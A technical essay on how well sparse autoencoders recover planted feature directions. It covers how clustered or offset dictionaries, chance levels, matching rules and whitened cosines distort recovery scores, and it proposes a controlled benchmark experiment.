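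They attribute the better use of latents on Pythia to heavier penalties on very active latents, but this contradicts their own formula, in which a latent's penalty falls as its activity rises. The squared penalty is also too small to explain much of the method's success. For 16 planted directions at $\rho = 0.9$, the smallest eigenvalue of the cosine matrix is about 0.06. The $\lambda_2$ used on Llama adds 0.0002 to it, and even the largest in the Pythia sweeps adds only 0.01.

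### Clustering or offset?

The coefficients in the spiked model are never negative, so the features' components along $v$ add up. Sixteen features with an average strength of 2 give a total of 32, and each direction has a cosine of about 0.95 with $v$, so the calculated mean activation has a length of about 30. The spread around it is only 3.4. This gives an outlier severity of about 9, compared with 0.12 at $\rho = 0$. Raising $\rho$ therefore changes both the angles between feature directions and the offset of the mean activation.

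An offset this large is enough to kill latents without any help from the angles. The formulas of Simon and colleagues for untrained SAEs need only the outlier severity, the number of inputs and the number of latents. For an SAE with 1,024 latents and the 2.56 million inputs over which Chaudhry and colleagues counted dead latents, they predict the following:

| | Predicted from the offset alone | Measured after training |
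|---|---|---|
| TopK, 16 active | 94% | 97.7% |
| TopK, 32 active | 90% | 96.5% |
| ReLU (AEN-SAE), 16 active | 29% | 40.9% |
| ReLU (AEN-SAE), 32 active | 29% | 41.0% |

The agreement isn't exact, and training can revive or kill latents. But the offset alone predicts the large gap between the two architectures. It also explains why the AEN-SAE has the same share of dead latents at both sparsity levels, since the ReLU formula doesn't depend on the number of active latents.

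The appendices do not rule out this explanation. Chaudhry and colleagues do not describe centring the planted data, and their SAEs start with a decoder bias of zero and have no way to revive dead latents. The proofs in the first appendix assume centred activations, but only to simplify the notation. Clustering and offset are therefore confounded, and training the same SAEs after subtracting the mean would be a simple control.

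Centring would also change what the experiment tests. All 1,024 directions share the same $v$, so after the mean is subtracted, the shared component of each activation depends only on the sum of the active coefficients. The rest of the activation is a sparse sum of the $u_j$, which form an ordinary random dictionary. The spiked model therefore puts all the directions in one narrow cone rather than in several clusters.

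The explained variance also looks less impressive because the shared axis holds about 41% of the variance around the mean, and one or two latents can reconstruct it. If they do so perfectly, TopK with 16 active latents explained only about 10% of the remaining variance, and the AEN-SAE about 17%.

Chaudhry and colleagues don't score the latents against the planted directions, so a live latent may not match any feature. One of their measurements suggests that many don't. They report the condition number of the active latents' directions, which is the largest eigenvalue of the directions' cosine matrix divided by the smallest. It was about 21 for the AEN-SAE, which they count in its favour, and 769 for an elastic net without adaptive weights. The calculated condition number for 16 of the planted directions is about 250. If the figure of 21 comes from inputs with about 16 active latents, the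 cosines between those latents are nearer 0.4 than 0.9, so the latents lie much further apart than the features they should match.

The planted directions are also much closer together than those measured in a language model. In the TopK SAEs on Llama, the median cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was apparently between 0.10 and 0.13, and the 90th percentile was at most 0.44. In the spiked model, each direction has a cosine of about 0.9 with each of the other 1,023.

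An experimenter could separate the effects of clustering and offset by giving each cluster its own shared vector. With 64 clusters of 16 features and the same coefficients, every direction would have 15 neighbours at a cosine of 0.9, but the 64 shared vectors would largely cancel in the mean. The outlier severity would be about 0.5, which is too low for either formula to predict many dead latents.

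### How encoders handle close directions

Suppose an SAE has learned every direction in a cluster correctly, and each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction. If one feature is active at strength 3 and the cosine between directions in the cluster is 0.9, each neighbouring latent gets a reading of 2.7. With coefficients spread evenly between 1 and 3, this false reading is higher than 85% of the genuine readings. A TopK encoder fills its places with these inactive neighbours and drops features that are active. At a cosine of 0.5, the false reading is 1.5, which is higher than only a quarter of the genuine readings.

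An encoder can avoid interference between two clustered features if its weights differ from the decoder directions. For a pair with cosine $s$, weights proportional to $d_1 - s\,d_2$ give zero when only the second feature is active. But the weights need a length of $1/\sqrt{1-s^2}$ to read the first feature at full strength. At a cosine of 0.9, that length is about 2.3, so interference from all the other features also grows by a factor of about 2.3.

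Matching Pursuit handles the same case easily. Once it has subtracted the active feature, nothing remains for the neighbour to respond to. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), theory guarantees recovery in one step only when coherence is small, but Matching Pursuit can find the active features in a highly coherent dictionary as long as large overlaps occur only within small groups.

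The same team tested this in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) by planting 20 feature directions in 20 dimensions. Eleven features were top-level, and three of those had three children each. Each child fired only with its parent, and siblings never fired together. They kept parents perpendicular to their children and raised the cosine between siblings from 0 to 0.9.

ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs failed even with a cosine of 0, because the latents for child features tilted towards the parent. Any hierarchy creates this ambiguity, even without clusters. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided this problem but pushed siblings into opposing directions. Matching Pursuit recovered the whole dictionary at cosines of 0 and 0.3, and part of it at 0.6. At 0.9 every SAE did badly, and Matching Pursuit used a single child latent for each parent.

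The merging calculation helps explain the failure at 0.9. Each child fires on 4% of inputs, so merging two of them adds an error of only about 0.3% of the activations' average squared length. Separate latents would still be better, but the small reduction in error pushes training only weakly toward them.

The test is easier than SynthSAEBench in several respects. Twenty features in 20 dimensions need no superposition, and the siblings are mutually exclusive, which suits Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit also had a more flexible stopping rule, adding latents until it had explained almost all of the input, while the other SAEs targeted the true average of 1.36 active features.

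If neighbours do fire together, Matching Pursuit makes large errors in their coefficients. Suppose two features with a cosine of 0.9 are both active at strength 5. The first latent it picks gets a coefficient of 9.5, because the activation's projection on that direction includes most of the other feature. The second then gets 0.95. Both latents have the right directions, and the code leaves only about 4% of the activation's squared length unexplained, but one feature appears ten times as strong as the other when they are equally strong.

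On real data, Matching Pursuit SAEs do learn directions that are closer together. Costa and colleagues found that, on images of handwritten digits, the directions in the dictionary overlapped more than those of the other SAEs, while the latents active on any one image overlapped less. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same pattern for vision models and a small language model. Nobody knows the true directions here, so the closeness could reflect real clusters or an encoder that works well despite redundant latents. The poor recovery of random directions in SynthSAEBench makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

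### Geometry built into the encoder

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out which arrangements of concepts suit each encoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept's activations from those of every other concept. A TopK latent fires when its pre-activation is among the k largest, which allows more flexible boundaries. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, so it fits poorly when some concepts need more dimensions than others.

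They tested both claims by planting groups of points. In two dimensions, some groups lay close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 on a group that a line could separate and at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In 128 dimensions, each of five groups occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a group's variance only when $k$ exceeded that group's dimension.

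Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an encoder that compares the activation's distances to a set of learned points. It scored an F1 of 1 on both groups in two dimensions. But these groups are clusters of activations, not of feature directions, and each activation belongs to only one group. In a model with superposition, an activation is a sum of several features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proves that a dictionary of points can't separate such a sum, because each point has to represent one particular combination of the active features. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while the main direction-based SAEs in the same study explained at least 84%.

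Other designs change the dictionary instead of the encoder, adding a penalty that pushes decoder directions apart. Chaudhry and colleagues mention one that keeps all the directions nearly perpendicular to each other. ConSDL, from Choi and colleagues, penalises similar latents only when they are active on the same input.

A penalty on the cosine between learned directions pulls the SAE away from the planted directions when those are clustered. For example, if the directions in a large cluster have a pairwise cosine of 0.9 and the penalty keeps the learned ones at 0.5, the average cosine between learned and planted directions can't exceed about 0.89. ConSDL's penalty would not affect features that never fire together, but it would separate close features that do, which are the ones that merge most easily.

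Without a penalty on the angles between latents, an SAE may learn the same direction twice. On Llama, the closest pair of latents in every TopK SAE had a cosine similarity of 1.000. The penalty removes both these duplicates and distinct latents that point in similar directions, so its benefit on real activations is weak evidence about whether the model's own directions are far apart.

### Curves and surfaces

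Some concepts, such as a feature that can lie anywhere on a circle, have no single correct set of directions. Four latents, pointing in opposite directions along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly with at most two active at a time, and any rotation of the four works equally well. The SAE can also place many latents around the circle and use one at a time. By calculation, 12 evenly spaced latents lose 2.3% of the energy, and neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.87. Seven lose 6.5%, with a cosine of 0.62. The cluster therefore gets tighter as the SAE assigns more latents to the circle.

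*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* planted 48 such objects in 128 dimensions, six each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. The objects all had the same average size, and each had a random orientation. Every input was the sum of one random point from each of four objects, plus a little noise. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active per input.

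For each object, the researchers picked as many latents as it has dimensions and measured how much of its contribution these latents could reproduce. The score peaked at about four active latents per input. With fewer active latents, unrelated groups of latents each covered fragments of an object, which the researchers call shattering. With more, many redundant latents fired on every point, which they call dilution. In between was compact capture, in which a small fixed group of latents spanned the object.

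With four active latents, each active object gets only one, and one latent can't reproduce a circle exactly, so the peak is probably a compromise and not full recovery. The test also involves almost no superposition, since the 48 objects need 126 of the space's 128 dimensions, counting a line segment as one. A larger collection of objects would make capture harder.

SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B were in the diluted regime. For curves representing concepts such as temperature, colour and year, the share of the curve explained kept rising as more latents were chosen, well after the number of latents exceeded the curve's number of dimensions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the same team at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a cold-weather latent that fires at one end of the temperature curve and an extreme-heat latent that fires at the other.

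On Llama, the researchers compared five ways of grouping the latents for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping them by which latents fire together, or tend not to, separated the three concepts most cleanly, while grouping them by the cosines between decoder directions failed. Latents that span a plane can be perpendicular to each other, and latents at distant points on a curve may not overlap, so an SAE can represent a single curved concept without its decoder directions forming a cluster.

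## Reading a recovery score when directions are not random

Researchers mostly compute recovery scores on random dictionaries, whose directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a learned direction close to one planted direction can hardly be close to another. When the planted directions are close together, untrained latents match some of them moderately well, and one trained latent can closely match several.

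### The chance level

Untrained latents score above zero. Choi and colleagues recorded 0.18 for TopK with 12,288 planted features, which is barely above the 0.146 that the best of 12,288 random latents reaches on average. By calculation, one-to-one matching lowers that chance level by less than 0.01.

A corrected score puts chance at 0 and perfect recovery at 1:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

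The table applies the correction to two of their SAEs. The chance levels and corrected scores are calculations from the law for random directions.

| Planted features | Chance | TopK | TopK, corrected | ReLU | ReLU, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.134 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.140 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 9,216 | 0.144 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 12,288 | 0.146 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

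The correction hardly changes high scores but more than halves the lowest ones. A corrected score is still an average, so a value of 0.5 could mean that the SAE found half the directions exactly and missed the rest, or that it found all of them roughly. A histogram of the matched cosines distinguishes these cases.

Uneven feature directions raise the chance level only if the untrained latents are uneven in the same way. If latents are spread evenly over the sphere, their cosines have the same distribution with any fixed direction, so it doesn't matter whether the dictionary is stretched or random. But an SAE can learn which axes carry the most variance without learning any features, and latents along those axes score higher. If 12,288 planted directions lie within 100 of the 768 dimensions, random latents in the same 100 dimensions reach about 0.39.

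Clustered directions also raise the chance level when there are few clusters. With 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, grouped into 64 clusters with pairwise cosines of 0.9, evenly spread latents score 0.21 by chance, while latents with the same covariance as the planted directions score roughly 0.4. With 4,096 clusters of four directions in 768 dimensions, the clusters cover the space almost evenly, so the chance level rises only from 0.148 to about 0.16.

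Korznikov and colleagues make the uneven draw by estimating the covariance of the activations from 100,000 tokens, drawing vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance and scaling each to length 1. To estimate the chance level in a planted test, the experimenter should draw as many vectors as the SAE has latents, score them with the same code as the SAE and average the scores over several draws. This estimate can be too low when nearly all the variance lies along one axis, because almost every vector then points along that axis and matches the other features badly. It is safer to compute the chance level with both even and covariance-matched draws and use the higher one.

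The comparison dictionary must also have the same shape as the learned one, meaning the same number of directions and dimensions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares 40 released SAE decoders with controls matched in this way. It first scales every direction to length 1, so that only the angles can differ.

For a clustered dictionary, a stricter comparison keeps each cluster's shared vector and redraws each member's unique part. At a pairwise cosine of 0.9, the redrawn members score about 0.9 against the planted ones. An SAE must score higher than that to show that it can distinguish members of the same cluster.

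### One latent at the centre of a cluster

Suppose a cluster has $m$ unit vectors $d_1, \dots, d_m$ with pairwise cosine $s$, and the SAE learns a single latent along their sum $c$. Then

$$\lVert c \rVert^2 = m + m(m-1)s, \qquad d_i \cdot c = 1 + (m-1)s.$$

Dividing the dot product by the length of $c$ gives the formula used earlier for a merged latent:

$$\cos(d_i, c) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)s}{m}}$$

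This example has 16,384 features in 4,096 clusters of four, with a pairwise cosine of 0.9 inside each cluster. All features fire equally often, and members of a cluster never fire together. The next table compares two SAEs with 4,096 latents each. In one, each latent lies at the centre of a cluster and fires for all four members. In the other, each latent matches one member exactly and fires only for that member. The values are calculated and ignore interference between clusters.

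| Measure | Latents at the centres | Latents on single members |
|---|---|---|
| Matched cosine score | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Mean best cosine | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Planted directions with a cosine of at least 0.95 | 100% | 25% |
| Uniqueness | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Share of energy reconstructed | 92.5% | 25% |

The SAE with latents at the centres cannot distinguish any feature from its three neighbours, yet its matched cosine score is almost perfect. Its mean best cosine is even higher than that of the SAE that recovered 4,096 features exactly. Training also favours it, because it reconstructs far more of the energy.

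In a random dictionary, a latent at the centre of four features has a cosine of only about 0.5 with each. Clustering the features raises the matched cosine score to 0.96, but the latent's F1 is 0.4 in both cases, so the SAE separates the features no better. Correcting the score against random latents barely changes this increase, but correcting it against a dictionary with latents at the cluster centres reduces the corrected score to zero.

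Merging lowers F1 here because the members fire at different times. If they always fired together, the merged latent would have a precision of 1 and a perfect F1. Unequal frequencies also hide merging. If one member accounts for 85% of the cluster's firings and the latent lies closest to it, the F1 is 0.92, although three of the four features are missing.

### What thresholds and matching rules miss

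A threshold on the cosine counts merged features as recovered if the cluster is tight enough. For a threshold $\tau$, this happens when

$$s \geq \frac{m\tau^2 - 1}{m - 1}.$$

With the common threshold of 0.8, a latent halfway between two features counts as recovering both if their cosine is at least 0.28. For a latent at the centre of a cluster of four, the cosine between members must be at least 0.52. Features in some random dictionaries are also close enough for this to happen. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 0.36. A latent halfway between two such features would have a cosine of 0.82 with both. The threshold for a clustered dictionary should therefore be higher than the cosine between a member and its cluster's centre.

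The matching rule determines how many features one latent can match. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares SAE dictionaries under three rules, at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. One-way matching requires only that a direction have a close enough partner. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching also requires the partner to have no closer match. Greedy one-to-one matching pairs the two most similar directions, removes both from the pool, and repeats.

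With latents at the cluster centres, one-way matching counts all 16,384 planted features as recovered. The two stricter rules count 4,096, so the score is 25% when divided by the number of planted features and 100% when divided by the number of latents. A one-to-one rule counts each latent at most once, but it does not test whether the latent separates its matched feature from neighbouring features.

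Uniqueness falls when several latents share the same nearest feature. It does not detect merged latents, which point at cluster centres, because each centre is nearest to a feature in a different cluster. It can also miss near-duplicates inside a tight cluster. Four latents close to the centre score 1 if each tilts slightly towards a different member.

A low correlation between latent values and true coefficients can have more than one cause. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* separates them by checking the dictionary first, then which latents the encoder selects, and then the coefficient correlation. In its tests the learned directions had the right lengths, but their cosines with the planted directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across types of SAE, so the problem was in the dictionary. In a clustered test, an SAE could instead have the right directions but select the latent for a neighbour of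 the active feature. The matched cosine would then be high, but the share of active latents that should be active would be low.

### Raw, centred and whitened cosines

Centring the activations doesn't change the cosines between directions, but subtracting the average direction from a dictionary does. In the spiked dictionary of Chaudhry and colleagues, all planted directions share one vector and have pairwise cosines of about 0.9. An untrained dictionary built around the same vector would also have cosines of about 0.9 with the planted directions. Removing the shared vector from both dictionaries lowers the typical cosine between them to 0.06 in 256 dimensions.

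Whitening changes the cosines again, and the whitened cosine has a useful interpretation. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The linear readout that responds to a direction $d$ with the least variation from everything else has weights proportional to $C^{-1}d$. The whitened cosine,

$$\frac{d^\top C^{-1} w}{\sqrt{(d^\top C^{-1} d)\,(w^\top C^{-1} w)}},$$

is the correlation across inputs between the best readouts for $d$ and for $w$.

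The right coordinates depend on what the experimenter wants to know:

| Question | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Does adding the learned direction to an activation have the same effect as adding the planted one? | Raw |
| Has the SAE found what distinguishes this feature from the others, beyond a component they all share? | Centred dictionary |
| Would the best linear detectors for the two directions give the same readings? | Whitened |

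In the earlier whitening example, the cosine was 0.995 in whitened coordinates and 0.71 in raw ones. These values are consistent because the two directions give nearly identical detectors, but adding one to an activation is a poor substitute for adding the other. The chance level has to be computed in the same coordinates as the score. If the experimenter stretched a random dictionary, whitening restores the lower chance level of random directions, so the score can fall after whitening even if recovery is no worse.

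### Benchmarks tested against a random dictionary

Real models have no planted dictionary, so researchers rank SAEs with indirect tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether three SAEBench tests track true recovery. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five architectures on SynthSAEBench, built synthetic versions of the tests, and computed the rank correlation between each test's score and the matched cosine score.

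Probing worked best, with a correlation of 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of two or three when the probe could use 16 latents. Targeted perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting. The spurious correlation test had a correlation of 0.65 at its standard setting, which switches off ten latents, but −0.64 when 500 were switched off. Even at the standard setting, it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

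These results affect how to read the evidence on whitening. Sarawatula and Klindt's largest gain, 372%, came from targeted perturbation, so it is weak evidence about recovery. Their gain of 0.055 in probing for ReLU SAEs is more credible because it exceeds 0.035, the smallest difference that Chanin considers reliable when comparing single runs of single-latent probing.

Chanin's own check depends on the planted directions, which are random. Three variants of the data halved the firing rates, raised them by half or made the coefficients 2.5 times as variable, but none changed the geometry of the directions. The correlation for the spurious correlation test ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across the variants, though these figures are imprecise because each variant had only five trained SAEs. The test may be sensitive to firing rates, so it could also be sensitive to the angles between directions,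 but nobody has checked.

Clusters would probably weaken probing as evidence. Suppose a latent merges four features that each fire on 1% of inputs and never together. The probing tasks use equal numbers of inputs with and without the target feature. Only about 3% of the inputs without the target contain one of its three neighbours, so the merged latent would reach an accuracy of about 98%, although its F1 over all inputs is 0.4. A probing test would detect the merging only if most of its negative examples contained the neighbours.

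Tests on real models have chance levels too. Chanin scored an SAE for Gemma-2-2B against two damaged copies. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, and the other had random weights with a threshold that gave the same L0. The last column is calculated with the random copy as the chance level.

| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
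| Probing, 5 datasets in the full version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 | 0.45 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.53 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.31 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.57 |
| Spurious correlations | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.21 |
| Targeted perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Probing and automatic descriptions don't use the decoder, so shuffling it has no effect on them. Shuffling would not change the matched cosine score either, because that score compares two sets of directions regardless of which encoder weights belong to which direction. But F1 and the coefficient correlation would fall sharply.

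### Agreement between training runs

Agreement between separately trained SAEs is another substitute for planted directions. In the synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, it tracked recovery more closely for coefficients (a correlation of 0.99) than for directions (0.90). The tests covered 16 settings, all with random directions, that combined four dictionary sizes with four degrees of uneven firing. Each data point was one method in one setting.

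These correlations may not hold on a clustered dictionary. If every run learns the cluster centres, the runs agree perfectly without recovering any features. Runs can also easily agree on the centres, because the activations determine them much more strongly than they determine the differences between members. Stretching also raises agreement. Two unrelated dictionaries of 12,288 random directions in the same 100 dimensions have an agreement of about 0.39.

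Duplicates can also inflate agreement. In the ConSDL ablation on Pythia-160M, agreement was 0.84 for the version that kept thousands of near-duplicates and 0.81 for the full method. Removing the duplicates lowered the 0.84 figure. Choi and colleagues therefore report agreement together with the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicated.

They also measured agreement at the level of clusters. Using activations from the image model CLIP, they grouped the directions from one run and assigned those from other runs to the nearest group. The rank correlation between the group sizes was 0.95 for ConSDL and 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs. Reporting agreement on both groups and single latents would help show whether an SAE reproduces only the broad arrangement or the individual directions as well.

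### Matched directions that never fire

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether latents that match a feature's direction also respond to the feature. The test used a small network that learned its own directions and stored 22 of 32 features in eight dimensions. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and paired each feature with the latent that had the highest absolute cosine with it. A cosine of at least 0.90 counted as recovery. Bal then activated each feature alone, switched off its matched latent and measured the change in the network's output.

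One SAE had four active latents per input and recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents never fired for their features. In a worse SAE with 13 active latents, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired for their features, which gives the paper's headline figure of 77%. That figure covers all 22 pairs, although only about 11% of the features in that SAE reached the 0.90 threshold. When Bal repeated the training with fixed computational settings, the matched latent never fired for 2 of 22 recovered features (9%) in the better SAE and 3 of 18 (17%) in the worse one. These are better estimates for matches that pass the threshold, though they come from one training run per SAE.

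All five failures in the repeat had the same cause. The network had stored pairs of features in nearly opposite directions, with cosines of about −0.999, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. Because its output cannot be negative, the latent fired for one feature and never for the other, yet both features counted as recovered under the absolute cosine. The absolute cosine with the missed feature was as high as 0.9998 in the better SAE.

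Switching the latent off could not affect the missed feature, but setting it to a negative value did affect it. In one case, this raised the right output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. The direction could therefore be used to steer the network but not to detect the feature.

Taking the absolute value of the cosine is harmless for a random dictionary in 768 dimensions, where even the closest pair among 16,384 directions has a cosine of about 0.21. It is unsafe when a network learns the directions, because Prieto and colleagues also found features in opposite pairs at some network sizes, and the absolute value would count a feature's opposite as a match. For SAEs whose latents cannot be negative, experimenters should score signed cosines.

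One-to-one matching would have lowered the score for these pairs without showing why. Bal instead matched each feature to its best latent independently, so that shared latents would show up. On a published SAE for GPT-2, Bal tested 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. Only seven concept directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with any latent, and one of the seven matched latents never fired for its concept. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal could not determine whether the latent responds to all of them. A component shared by all the concept directions could produce the same pattern, and repeating the matching in whitened coordinates would test that.

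### Is a random dictionary the easy case?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an architecture which fails on SynthSAEBench has little hope on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues claim that a more realistic setting than theirs would only be harder. Both arguments hold only if random data is the easier case.

This is well supported for angles, because close directions make sparse codes less stable and make latents more likely to merge features. A large offset also adds dead latents.

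But real models differ from the benchmark in more than their angles, and some of these differences make recovery easier. Larger models have more dimensions, which reduces interference between random directions. Very uneven energies help an SAE learn the strong features cleanly, and uneven firing rates doubled TopK's score in the largest dictionary Choi and colleagues tested.

More realistic data does not always lower scores. BatchTopK found almost no features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. On SynthSAEBench, which adds hierarchy and correlation, all the SAEs in Chanin's study, including BatchTopK, scored about 0.56 to 0.79 on matched cosine. Correcting for a chance level of 0.148 gives about 0.48 to 0.75. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the benchmark also has more dimensions and fewer latents than features.

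Structure can also favour particular architectures. Matching Pursuit scored poorly on SynthSAEBench but recovered a small hierarchical dictionary that ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs failed to recover. That dictionary had only 20 features in 20 dimensions, so either its size or its structure could explain the reversal.

Whether a failure on SynthSAEBench carries over to real models depends on its cause. An SAE with too few latents mixes features at any angle, and a latent for a child feature can tilt towards its parent even when the two features are perpendicular. Such failures are strong evidence of trouble on real models. Matching Pursuit's overfitting is weaker evidence, because it depends on crowding and shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. A failure caused by too little training data, as may have happened to TopK at 12,288 features, provides little evidence about real models. The lower-bound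 argument therefore applies to diagnosed faults, but a low score alone does not rule out an architecture.

A network whose directions are known but were learned in training would be a useful middle ground. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes one in which eight of the 8,192 neurons in a layer are active at a time. Each neuron adds a known vector to the model's activations, so researchers can compare an SAE's directions with the learned ones. They also know the true dictionary size and sparsity, and can give the SAE the same values.

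### A test that changes only the geometry

SynthSAEBench makes a controlled test simple because it draws the coefficients before multiplying them by the dictionary. An experimenter can combine one stream of coefficients with several dictionaries. Every feature then fires on the same inputs with the same strength in every version, and the true L0 stays at about 34. All directions should have length 1 so that each feature's energy also stays the same.

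| Version | How to make it | Calculated property |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw directions from the sphere | Nearest-neighbour cosine 0.148 |
| Offset | Add a bias of length 140 in a random direction | Outlier severity about 5, angles unchanged |
| Stretched | Multiply the random directions by $r^{-0.39}$ on axis $r$, then rescale to length 1 | Effective dimension about 100 |
| Sibling clusters | Give each group of four siblings a shared vector, with a pairwise cosine of 0.5 or 0.9 | Centre cosine 0.79 or 0.96 |
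| Scrambled clusters | Keep the clustered directions but assign them to features from different trees | Same angles, different co-firing |
| Borrowed | Use directions from a published SAE | Measure before training |

The benchmark's features divide evenly into the 4,096 groups of four that the clustered versions need. Its trees contain 2,688 groups of four siblings that never fire together, and the other 5,632 features make up the remaining 1,408 groups. In the scrambled version, the experimenter should swap directions only between features with similar firing rates. Since the sibling and scrambled versions have identical angles, a difference between them then comes from which neighbours fire together.

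*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* lists EleutherAI's Pythia-160M dictionaries as a source of directions for the borrowed version of the test. They have 768 dimensions, like the benchmark, and between about 4,100 and 65,500 directions. Planting some of these directions would test a geometry closer to that of published SAEs, including any merging and duplication that training produced.

The experimenter should subtract the mean activation in every version except the offset one, where centring would restore the random version. Overlap between features that fire together changes the total variance even if each feature's energy is fixed. Scaling the activations in each version to the same average length, such as the benchmark's 28, keeps the learning rate comparable across versions.

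Each version needs SAEs with 4,096 latents, the recommended width, and with 16,384, one for every feature. If merging disappears at the larger width, the shortage of latents caused it. The SAEs would be TopK, L1 and Matching Pursuit, which choose active latents in three different ways, and all should have an L0 of 34. Using both cluster cosines gives eight versions, so three architectures and five random seeds make 120 runs at each width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 15 to 20 minutes per run for the narrow SAEs, so the 120 narrow runs would take 30 to 40 hours on one GPU. The wide SAEs would take longer.

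The experimenter should report several numbers for every run:

| Number | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Signed matched cosine score, chance level and corrected score | Whether the SAE beats an untrained dictionary with similar geometry |
| Cosine with the cluster centre and with the best member | Whether latents have merged |
| Share of planted features with their own latent above the centre cosine | How many features the SAE separates |
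| Precision, recall and F1, by frequency band | Whether latents fire for the right feature, and whether rare features are missing |
| F1 of linear probes trained on the same activations | How well any linear readout could do |
| Coefficient correlation | Whether the encoder estimates strengths correctly |
| Explained variance, measured L0 and dead latents | Whether training worked |
| Agreement between seeds | Whether agreement still tracks recovery |

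The probes need retraining for each version because clustering makes detection harder. To ignore the other three members of a cluster with pairwise cosines of 0.9, a linear readout needs a weight vector about 2.75 times as long as usual. This raises the calculated typical interference from the rest of the dictionary from 0.21 to 0.58 of a feature's strength. If an SAE's F1 falls only as fast as the probes' F1, the drop reflects the harder task rather than a new kind of failure.

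The effect of geometry is the difference in scores between each version and the random one, with the same coefficients, architecture, width and seed. At 4,096 latents, the merging calculation predicts that sibling clusters with a cosine of 0.9 will raise the matched cosine score and lower F1. The same runs would test the lower-bound argument. If an architecture consistently scores higher on a structured dictionary than on the random one, on both F1 and the corrected score, the random dictionary was not the easy case for that architecture.
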